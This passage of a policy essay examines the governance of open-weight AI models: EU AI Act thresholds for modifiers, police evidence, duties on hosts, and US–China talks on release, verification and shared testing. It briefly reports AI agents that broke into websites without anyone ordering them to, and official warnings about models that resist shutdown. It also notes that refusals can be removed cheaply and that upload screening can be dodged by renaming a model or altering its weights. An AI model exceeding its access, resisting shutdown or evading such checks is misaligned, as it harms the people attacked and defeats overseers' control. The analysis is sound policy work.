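Someone who modifies a model can become a provider under the EU AI Act if the modification significantly changes the model's abilities or risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this happens only in exceptional cases, when the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

For DeepSeek-V3, a third of the original training compute is about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, enough to train it on another five trillion tokens. Harmful changes take far less. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on weapons-related biology, they used about a six-hundredth of the training needed to reach that threshold. Removing a model's refusals usually takes even less.

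Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that fixed thresholds apply to modifiers who can't find out or estimate how much computation was used to train the original model. If the original has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. That is about what it took to train DeepSeek-V3 from scratch, so a hobbyist could make almost any change to a model with systemic risk without reaching the threshold.

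Even modifiers who cross the one-third threshold owe fairly little, because, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), their duties cover only the modification. Orrick notes that the threshold doesn't apply to the original developer, whose later training always counts as part of the same model. So if Z.ai trained the refusals out of a GLM model, it would remain responsible for the result, but the AI Act would probably require nothing of a stranger who made the same change.

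A high compute threshold makes sense because thousands of companies fine-tune open models for customer service or translation, and making each of them document a model they didn't build would be pointless. But the amount of computation has little to do with what a modification is for. Rules about purpose would be better targeted, and criminal law already has some. Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to supply a program or data believing that someone is likely to use it for hacking. A person who advertises a model without safeguards to criminals could plausibly be guilty of this offence. However, prosecutors would have to prove what the person believed, which would be hard if the model's page described it as a tool for security research.

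### The person who uses it

Breaking into a clinic's computers is a crime in most countries, whatever tools the attacker used, but finding and convicting the attacker is harder than outlawing the act. The June order directs the US Attorney General to prioritize enforcing existing criminal laws against people who use AI to hack, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*.

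Britain's investigatory powers, which RUSI wants the government to clarify, would give the police very different evidence depending on where the attacker ran the model:

- If the attacker used a closed model, its developer may have the whole conversation as well as account details. British police can ask for these, though the developer is usually in another country.
- If the attacker used a hosting company's service, that company may have similar records, but it may also have promised its customers not to keep them.
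- If the attacker rented a bare server and installed the model on it, the landlord may know only who paid and when.
- If the attacker used a computer at home, nobody else has any records. The police would have to seize the machine or, with a warrant, hack into it, and they would first have to know whose it was.

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act was written mainly for phone and internet companies. It defines a telecommunications operator broadly, but the term may not cover every company that rents out servers to run a model. A question someone types into a model on their own computer may not count as a communication either, since nobody else receives it. An investigator who misjudges either point might apply for the wrong warrant and put the evidence at risk.

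### The gaps, and what hosts could do about them

Each party in the example can do something risky that the law of December 2026 doesn't deal with:

- The developer can publish a capable model without testing it for misuse, if its training stays under 10²⁵ operations in the EU or 10²⁶ in California.
- The hosting site can offer copies with the refusals removed, and has no clear duty to look for them.
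- The company that runs the model doesn't have to check who its customers are or what they are doing with a stripped model.
- The hobbyist can remove safeguards or restore dangerous knowledge with a tiny fraction of the computation that would make them a provider.
- The attacker commits a crime, but can do it on a machine that leaves no records with anyone else.

MacCarthy's proposal focuses on the second and third gaps. He wants the United States to ban models that fail a mandatory safety test and enforce the ban through sites like Hugging Face and cloud companies like Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The usual objection is that only law-abiding people would lose access. He replies that governments ban guns and stolen credit cards even though criminals still get them, because a ban makes them harder to find and less attractive to use.

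The comparison with stolen cards is fairly good for a hosting site, but a downloaded model never stops working the way a card number does when the bank cancels it. A ban would have to come before many people had copies, and it would do the most good against people who hadn't thought to download the model in advance.

Identifying the banned files would also take some work. A site could compare each upload with a list of fingerprints of banned files, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. It could search for labels like "abliterated", but uploaders could switch to other names. It could also run each model on a set of dangerous requests. If each test cost $100, a figure assumed here for illustration, testing Hugging Face's two million models would cost $200 million. Testing only the few thousand most capable ones would cost a few hundred thousand dollars and cover most of the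 danger, because a weak model can't help an attacker much even if it never refuses.

Companies that run models could do more than libraries, because they have a continuing relationship with their customers. A law could require them to verify the identity of anyone who rents enough chips to run a very large model, keep basic records for the police, and close accounts used for attacks. Going further would be risky. A cloud company that automatically blocked suspicious requests might have obstructed Hugging Face's investigators, as the closed models did, whereas identity checks and record-keeping would not have. These two requirements would also cost small hosts proportionately more than Amazon, and some customers choose open models so that nobody keeps records of what they ask.

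These duties would have the most effect on the largest models, which few people can run at home. Most users of Kimi K3.1 Pro depend on a hosting company that a court could reach, unless the company is in a country that won't cooperate. The operator of BOSSAI ran stripped models locally, so duties on cloud companies would not have applied. MacCarthy recognises the problem of hosts abroad and suggests requiring any model sold in the United States, open or closed, to comply with American safety rules. Foreign companies that want American customers would then have a reason to test their models, but a company that publishes weights and sells nothing would not.

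## Why competing states find common rules hard to agree

A country that tested every model built on its territory would still be exposed to models that companies publish elsewhere. In his post for Anthropic, Amodei concludes that testing has to be global and include China. Governments have discussed AI's dangers together since 2023, but none of the main international texts they have agreed on sets conditions for publishing a model's weights.

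### What governments have agreed so far

Four summits have brought the leading AI countries together:

| Summit | Result | Who declined |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU signed a declaration on severe risks from frontier models | Nobody of note |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared risk thresholds, and 16 companies made voluntary safety commitments | China attended but didn't sign |
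| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | The US and the UK |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US and China, endorsed a declaration built on voluntary measures | No major AI power |

The most widely signed texts require the least of their signatories. The commitments companies made in Seoul come closest to covering open weights. These companies, including Zhipu (now Z.ai), promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. Deploying a model could include publishing its weights, but the commitments mention weights only in a promise to protect unreleased ones from theft.

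In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Although the panel summarises evidence on civilian AI and can't prescribe policy, the United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026. China has proposed a separate World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai.

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. China wanted the UN to be the main channel for global rules and objected to American restrictions on its AI industry, according to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

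When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, he and President Trump agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Xi said the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to China's account in Stan (2026), *‘Always under human control’*. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, was quick to set limits. He wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.)

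### What the Shenzhen meeting produced

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Nine days earlier, Treasury Secretary Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could matter for open weights, but it is unclear whether it took place.

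The clearest result concerned weapons. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Trump also claimed, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, that they had agreed on "joint guardrails", and said that both wanted "moderate regulations". Chinese state media gave a vaguer account. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. The two sides also promised an action plan for their overall relationship, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

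Neither the September agreement nor anything announced in Shenzhen covers the release of weights. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### One release is enough

A rule against publishing a dangerous model works only if every developer able to publish one follows it. If n developers each hold back with probability q, independently of one another, the chance that all of them do is

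$$P = q^n$$

| Developers able to publish | Each holds back with 95% probability | Each holds back with 99% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 98% |
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |

The least careful developer matters most. If nine developers each hold back with 99% probability and the tenth with only 50%, the chance that all ten hold back is 46%, lower than if each did so with 95% probability. An agreement between very strict American companies would therefore achieve little if one capable Chinese company stayed outside it, and the same is true with the countries reversed.

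Even if ten developers all want to publish only safe models, one may still publish a dangerous model, because each has to estimate the danger for itself. The developer with the lowest estimate will publish, so the outcome for the whole group depends on that estimate. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse.

A policy that DeepSeek published in December 2026 shows how one company's release can loosen another's restraint. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes three tiers, which DeepSeek applies separately to each kind of risk:

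1. If a model is less capable than the strongest open-weight model, DeepSeek can publish it.
2. If it matches or exceeds that model, DeepSeek has to do more analysis, reduce the risks and approve the release internally.
3. If it reaches the global frontier, DeepSeek can't publish the weights without documented evidence that the model stays safely below the company's red lines.

The lines between these tiers move whenever another developer publishes a better model. A model that needed special approval in March could be released without it in June because a rival had published a stronger one in April. This follows from judging each model by its marginal risk, but if every developer used the same rule, the dangerous ability could become public without anyone ever deciding that it should.

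The best reply to the objection that restraint will eventually fail is that delay is still valuable. Suppose each of ten developers has a 5% chance of publishing a dangerous model each month. The first release then comes after about two and a half months on average. If an agreement cuts each developer's monthly chance to 1%, the average wait rises to about ten and a half months. There is still a 97% chance that someone publishes within three years, but defenders gain about eight months on average.

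Restraint is also easier while few people have a dangerous capability, as Pilz and colleagues argued about a pause among AI developers. Nobody could organise a pause among everyone with a computer, but in January 2012 about 40 virologists paused their research on making bird flu more transmissible. They planned to stop for 60 days, and the pause lasted a year.

### Why a follower gains more from openness than a leader

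The US and Chinese governments have both decided that open models serve their national interest. The US *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 says that open models could become global standards in business and research and therefore have "geostrategic value". It lets developers decide whether to publish their models but tells the government to create a supportive environment for open ones. Three days later, China released its own plan for global AI governance, which presents AI as a potential international public good and encourages cross-border open-source communities.

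Publishing a model's weights is usually worth more to whoever is behind. Suppose the leading company earns $10 billion a year from a closed model because it is the best available. Publishing the weights would cost it $8 billion of that and bring in $2 billion from new cloud customers and wider influence, a net loss of $6 billion. A follower that would earn only $1 billion from a closed model would give that up and gain the same $2 billion, a net gain of $1 billion. Its free model would also take customers from the leader, which the follower's government may count as a further benefit.

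A country whose developer releases a model bears only part of the resulting harm. Suppose a release brings that country $1 billion in benefits but causes $4 billion of expected damage worldwide, a fifth of it at home. The country's expected loss is $800 million, which still leaves it $200 million better off, so its government has no selfish reason to prevent the release.

Trump gave the leading country's view in September. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and he estimated the American lead at one to two years. That is much longer than most estimates of how far open models trail closed ones. Companies' unreleased models could explain part of the difference, but Trump also has an obvious reason to give a high estimate.

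If this account is right, Chinese companies should become less open as they catch up. There are some signs that they are. Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship, Beijing has proposed export controls on the most capable models, and DeepSeek's policy is strictest for models at the frontier. DeepSeek hasn't closed any particular model, though. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reports that the company will now decide separately whether to offer a model through its own service and whether to publish its weights. Fear of misuse would also lead to these changes, so they don't show which motive matters more.

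The strongest reason to think states might limit openness is that a follower gains less from it as it approaches the frontier. At that point, both it and the leader could have more to lose than to gain from a dangerous release. If the limit covered only a few models, both could still promote all the others. Timing would be difficult, though, because a country that had just lost its lead would have a new reason to publish. The SIPRI (2025) report on civilian AI and international security also warns that open releases of highly capable models could affect how countries compete.

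### Countries that rely on both powers

Most governments will never train a frontier model and take no part in the American–Chinese dialogue. Ukraine built its national language model on Gemma, an open-weight model from Google. The foreword to a Tony Blair Institute report describes sovereignty in this case as "owning the adaptation layer", the part of the system that Ukraine tunes for its own needs. The institute promotes open models to middle-sized powers, and Larry Ellison of the cloud company Oracle is a major donor. Ukraine can keep its copy of Gemma whatever Google does, but it has no say in whether Google publishes a better model.

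A country in this position could see a deal between Washington and Beijing to withhold capable models as two producers agreeing to stop giving away their product. It might refuse to help enforce the deal, and one willing host would be enough to keep the model files available.

Poorer countries also worry that they can't judge the models they already use. At an AI safety summit in Barbados, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said many countries lack the expertise to assess AI systems and called for a global framework for independent evaluation, according to TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks*. The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, asked for investment so that countries could develop AI locally. Open models help with both, since a university can inspect and adapt a model it has downloaded. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*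 (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, sets these benefits against the risk of proliferation.

A better offer might win these countries over. Gomes expects restriction alone to push people towards unsupervised suppliers, and thinks fewer would leave if they had subsidised access to monitored cloud services. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly lets states that give up nuclear weapons keep a right to civilian nuclear technology. But a cloud service is easier to withdraw than a reactor, as Anthropic's customers found in June. A government could reasonably want the weights as a guarantee, but such a deal couldn't include them for the most dangerous models.

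### What a rival can check

States don't usually accept limits on themselves without a way to catch the other side cheating, and training a model in secret is fairly easy. About 750 chips could train R1's base model in four months while drawing about a megawatt of electricity, no more than a mid-sized factory. The largest training runs need far more power and are harder to hide, but a satellite can't show whether a huge data centre is training a model for use as a weapon or answering customers' questions.

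Gomes proposes chips that keep a verifiable record of large training runs and limit how much work they do for anyone who hasn't allowed such checks. An international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would oversee the system. Gomes acknowledges that older chips lack these features, that checking so many chips would be difficult, and that the system raises civil liberties concerns.

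Competing states also distrust each other's chips. In July 2025 the Chinese authorities summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chips contained a backdoor, which Nvidia denied. It's hard to imagine them accepting American chips with built-in monitoring, or the Pentagon buying Chinese chips that have it.

A rule about releasing models is easier to check than a rule about training them, because publication is visible to everyone and no inspector has to enter a laboratory. If a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, American officials can download them the same day and test them without asking permission. CAISI did this with GLM-5.2, and Chinese officials can do the same with Amazon's Ergo.

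The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain couldn't agree on inspections, so their Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests only in the air, in space and under water, where they could detect them from a distance. The treaty left out underground tests, which were much harder to distinguish from earthquakes.

But the comparison also shows a weakness in a rule on release, which is that a breach can't be undone. A forbidden nuclear test would have been a serious provocation, but it wouldn't have given everyone a bomb. By the time the other side detects a forbidden release, the model is already available to everyone. Good detection could still deter a state that fears punishment. The rule also wouldn't cover what Amodei fears most, a powerful model trained in secret for China's army.

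States could also evade a ban on releasing model weights. In early 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first Llama model, and within about a week someone had posted them on an internet forum. A government could arrange a similar leak and blame a thief, and nobody outside could easily prove otherwise. It could also pass the weights secretly to an ally. An agreement would probably have to make each state responsible for leaks from its own companies, whatever their cause. This would give governments a reason to improve security, though it would sometimes punish them for a real theft.

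Two states might agree that a model is public but disagree about whether it breaks a common rule. A tester who retrains the model for months could find an ability that the developer's tests missed. The developer's government could then say that the model was safe when released and that the tester made it dangerous. Any agreement would need to specify how much retraining the tests should include.

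### Nuclear material, biological weapons and encryption

Controls on nuclear weapons have worked better than many people expected, partly because the material is scarce and physical. The IAEA treats about eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a first bomb, and its inspectors can weigh what a plant holds to check whether any is missing. Inspectors can't track the theft of model weights this way, because copying a file leaves the original complete.

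The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is a closer match in one respect, because much of the equipment and knowledge it deals with also has peaceful uses. The convention has no inspectors, and any it had would struggle to tell weapons work from vaccine work. The Soviet Union joined it and then greatly expanded a secret weapons programme. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan for inspections, arguing that they wouldn't catch cheats and could expose companies' secrets.

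Most states seem to have stayed out of biological warfare even though the ban on it has no inspectors, probably in part because biological weapons are unreliable and few armies want them. Many companies and governments do want open models, and they would be more likely to break a rule without inspectors if doing so made money.

Encryption software is the closest comparison to a publicly released model. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a 1996 agreement among mostly Western countries on exports of arms and dual-use technology, covers strong encryption but exempts software already in the public domain. The Biden administration's short-lived rule on exporting model weights similarly exempted open models. China isn't a member of Wassenaar, so extending the arrangement to weights would leave out the largest source of open models.

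These cases suggest that controls should apply before publication, while the weights are held in a few data centres that governments can identify, and should cover a narrow set of models. The further the controls extended into ordinary commercial software, the more they would resemble the encryption controls that failed.

### What counts as dangerous, and who tests

Governments don't agree on what they are trying to prevent. In Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation describes especially sharp differences between rich and poor countries. The UN has discussed autonomous weapons since 2013, but talks on a binding treaty recently suffered another setback.

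The stated concerns of the United States and China differ less than one might expect. The American review of new models concentrates on hacking. DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. China's official standards committee has also begun to warn about models that get around their safeguards or resist being switched off, according to the Bulgarian news report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*.

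States can agree on a list of risks and still disagree about what each one covers. "Harmful manipulation" might mean deceiving a pensioner about her savings or criticising the government. The United States would be unwise to accept a test that Beijing could use to call a model dangerous because it discusses politics freely. Chinese officials might suspect that American tests are designed to find fault with Chinese models, especially when Bessent blames those models for attacks and says that America must stay ahead.

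It matters who runs the tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to the US Commerce Department, which also restricts chip exports to China. Chinese companies could hardly treat it as neutral, even if its measurements are accurate. American companies would be just as reluctant to give unreleased model weights to a Chinese institute. The US, Britain and several allies have a network of government AI testing bodies, but China isn't a member. The UN might be acceptable to more countries, but its scientific panel reviews evidence and has no laboratory.

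Developers can also test their own models, but Chinese developers have rarely published the results. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, found published safety tests for 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, according to the same Bulgarian report. Many of those models were presumably too small or specialised to need much testing, so the figure exaggerates the gap. Even so, foreign governments have few published results to check.

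Open models arguably don't need a single tester, because each country can test the other's published weights. Before publication, each can test its own models by an agreed method. If both find the same dangerous ability in an older public model, they have some reason to trust each other's results on a new one. This would take time, and it would work only if both kept testing older models honestly even when the results embarrassed their own companies.

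### Whether chips are part of the bargain

China has objected to American technology restrictions since the first talks in Geneva. The latest American chip rule took effect on the day the presidents met in Shenzhen, and Beijing threatened to retaliate unless the two sides found a solution. A Chinese negotiator might ask why China should restrain its open models, which help it compete, while the United States keeps restricting the chips China needs to compete in other ways.

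American officials see chip controls as a way to protect their lead and may not want to trade them for safety promises. But Trump has sounded more flexible. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, he suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced.

That remark shows how a trade could work and why Beijing might doubt it. Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress in November, and he has two years left in office. A promise to sell chips in 2029 would depend on his successor. Weights that China withheld in the meantime would lose their value as newer models came out, so China would make its concession first and might get nothing in return. If the United States went first, it couldn't recover the chips it had delivered.

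Negotiating AI safety separately from export controls may be easier. Western governments restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War and still reached nuclear arms agreements with it. Chinese officials seem willing to do something similar for now. Beijing's account of the Shenzhen meeting didn't mention chip controls, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), though both sides discussed AI safety. That could also mean the AI safety discussion was too vague to use as leverage. A binding limit on model releases would matter more to the United States, so China would have more reason to demand something in return.

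Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve talks, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He also thinks anything like an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

### An agreement on biological misuse

A narrower agreement could cover only people whom both governments want to stop. In *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, written for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, Lopez Conte (2026) examines the growing risk that open models spread among malicious groups outside any state's control, and why policy has not kept up. UNIDIR had already begun a project to examine whether existing non-proliferation and arms control frameworks could help (*Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence*, 2025). Such an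 agreement would avoid the hardest problem of verification because it would not cover each state's own secret models, but it would also not address threats from those states.

Biology is the most promising subject for common rules. A pathogen released in one country could soon reach the other, so neither can expect to escape the harm. Amodei thinks limited cooperation may be possible for this reason. A 2004 UN Security Council resolution, which both countries voted for, also provides a legal basis to build on. It requires every state to keep biological, chemical and nuclear weapons out of the hands of non-state groups and to control related materials.

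The two governments could ask their developers to test whether a retrained model would help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, and to withhold the weights if it would. If filtering turns out to work on large models, developers could publish models without the relevant knowledge, and few ordinary users would lose much.

The Soviet Union worked with the United States to eradicate smallpox while producing the virus as a weapon. So rival states can cooperate against a disease, but their cooperation proves little about what they do in secret. Anthropic's reports of state-supported scientists using Claude for risky research would make it harder for rival states to assume good faith.

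Setting the threshold for withholding a model is a more immediate problem. The trial of 153 novices was too small to establish how much the models of 2025 helped, and each new model would need testing before release. The governments might have to settle for a cheaper written test that predicts laboratory success only roughly. They would then withhold some harmless models and allow some dangerous ones, and each would suspect the other of making its errors deliberately.

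### Shared test methods

Agreeing on how to test models requires smaller concessions from both sides than agreeing on what to withhold. Bessent has said he expects an exchange of methods, and developers in both countries are moving toward similar ones. DeepSeek says it will switch off its service's outer safeguards when it tests models it might publish, and OpenAI went further by testing gpt-oss after malicious fine-tuning. A common method could specify how many attempts a tester makes, what tools the model gets and how much retraining it undergoes. Two laboratories could then compare results without first arguing about the setup.

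It would be a mistake for competing states to publish their test questions, because developers could train on them until the scores no longer measured their models' abilities. In hacking or biology, anyone who reads a good test also learns which abilities the tester considers most useful to an attacker. The two sides could share the procedure and keep their questions private, then check that both sets of questions rank a few older models in the same order. If they don't, one of the tests is probably measuring something else.

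The stronger objection is that tests without consequences might only create an appearance of control. A company could follow the method perfectly, find that its model was dangerous and publish it anyway. The method would still be useful because it would give the other government and its defenders a result they could understand, and governments can't agree on a limit until they can measure what they want to limit.

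### Incident warnings and notice of a release

The incident channel, meant to prevent misunderstandings, is the only one of these ideas that the two countries have formally adopted. OpenAI's agents recently broke into several websites, including an Australian government data portal, without anyone ordering them to. If American agents did this to a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake it for an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche called a hotline "a step in the right direction" for such cases.

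A hotline between the US and China is only useful if both sides answer it, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the US shot down a Chinese balloon. The two countries also haven't publicly defined what counts as an incident. The investor Stephen Wu asks whether the term covers a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it's unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

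Open weights make the channel less useful, because the Chinese government couldn't honestly promise to stop an attack by an unknown person running a downloaded copy of Kimi. A government could still send a warning that describes the attack and the flaws it uses, so that the other country can protect itself. The Center for Data Innovation's *Enhancing International Collaboration To Improve Open-Source AI Safety and Security* (2024) proposes a standard way of reporting AI safety incidents across countries, which would make such warnings quicker to write and understand. The centre favours open-source AI and is part of a think tank that takes money from technology companies.

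The channel could be more useful for managing the risks of open-weight models if states used it to give warning before a release as well as after an attack. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching long-range ballistic missiles. Russia said it would keep giving this notice even when it suspended its last major nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023. Notification may have lasted because it takes little effort, benefits both sides and doesn't limit the weapons either can own.

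A developer could similarly tell both governments a month before publishing the weights of a frontier model, and share its test results. Moonshot did part of this by accident when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro twelve days before publishing the weights. Software makers could use the month to fix the flaws that the model is best at finding, but a month is much too short for a hospital that has to replace equipment. Developers would also worry that a rival might learn their plans. Some would fear that a government would use the notice to block the release, which might keep them out of a voluntary scheme unless governments promised in advance to use the notice only to prepare.
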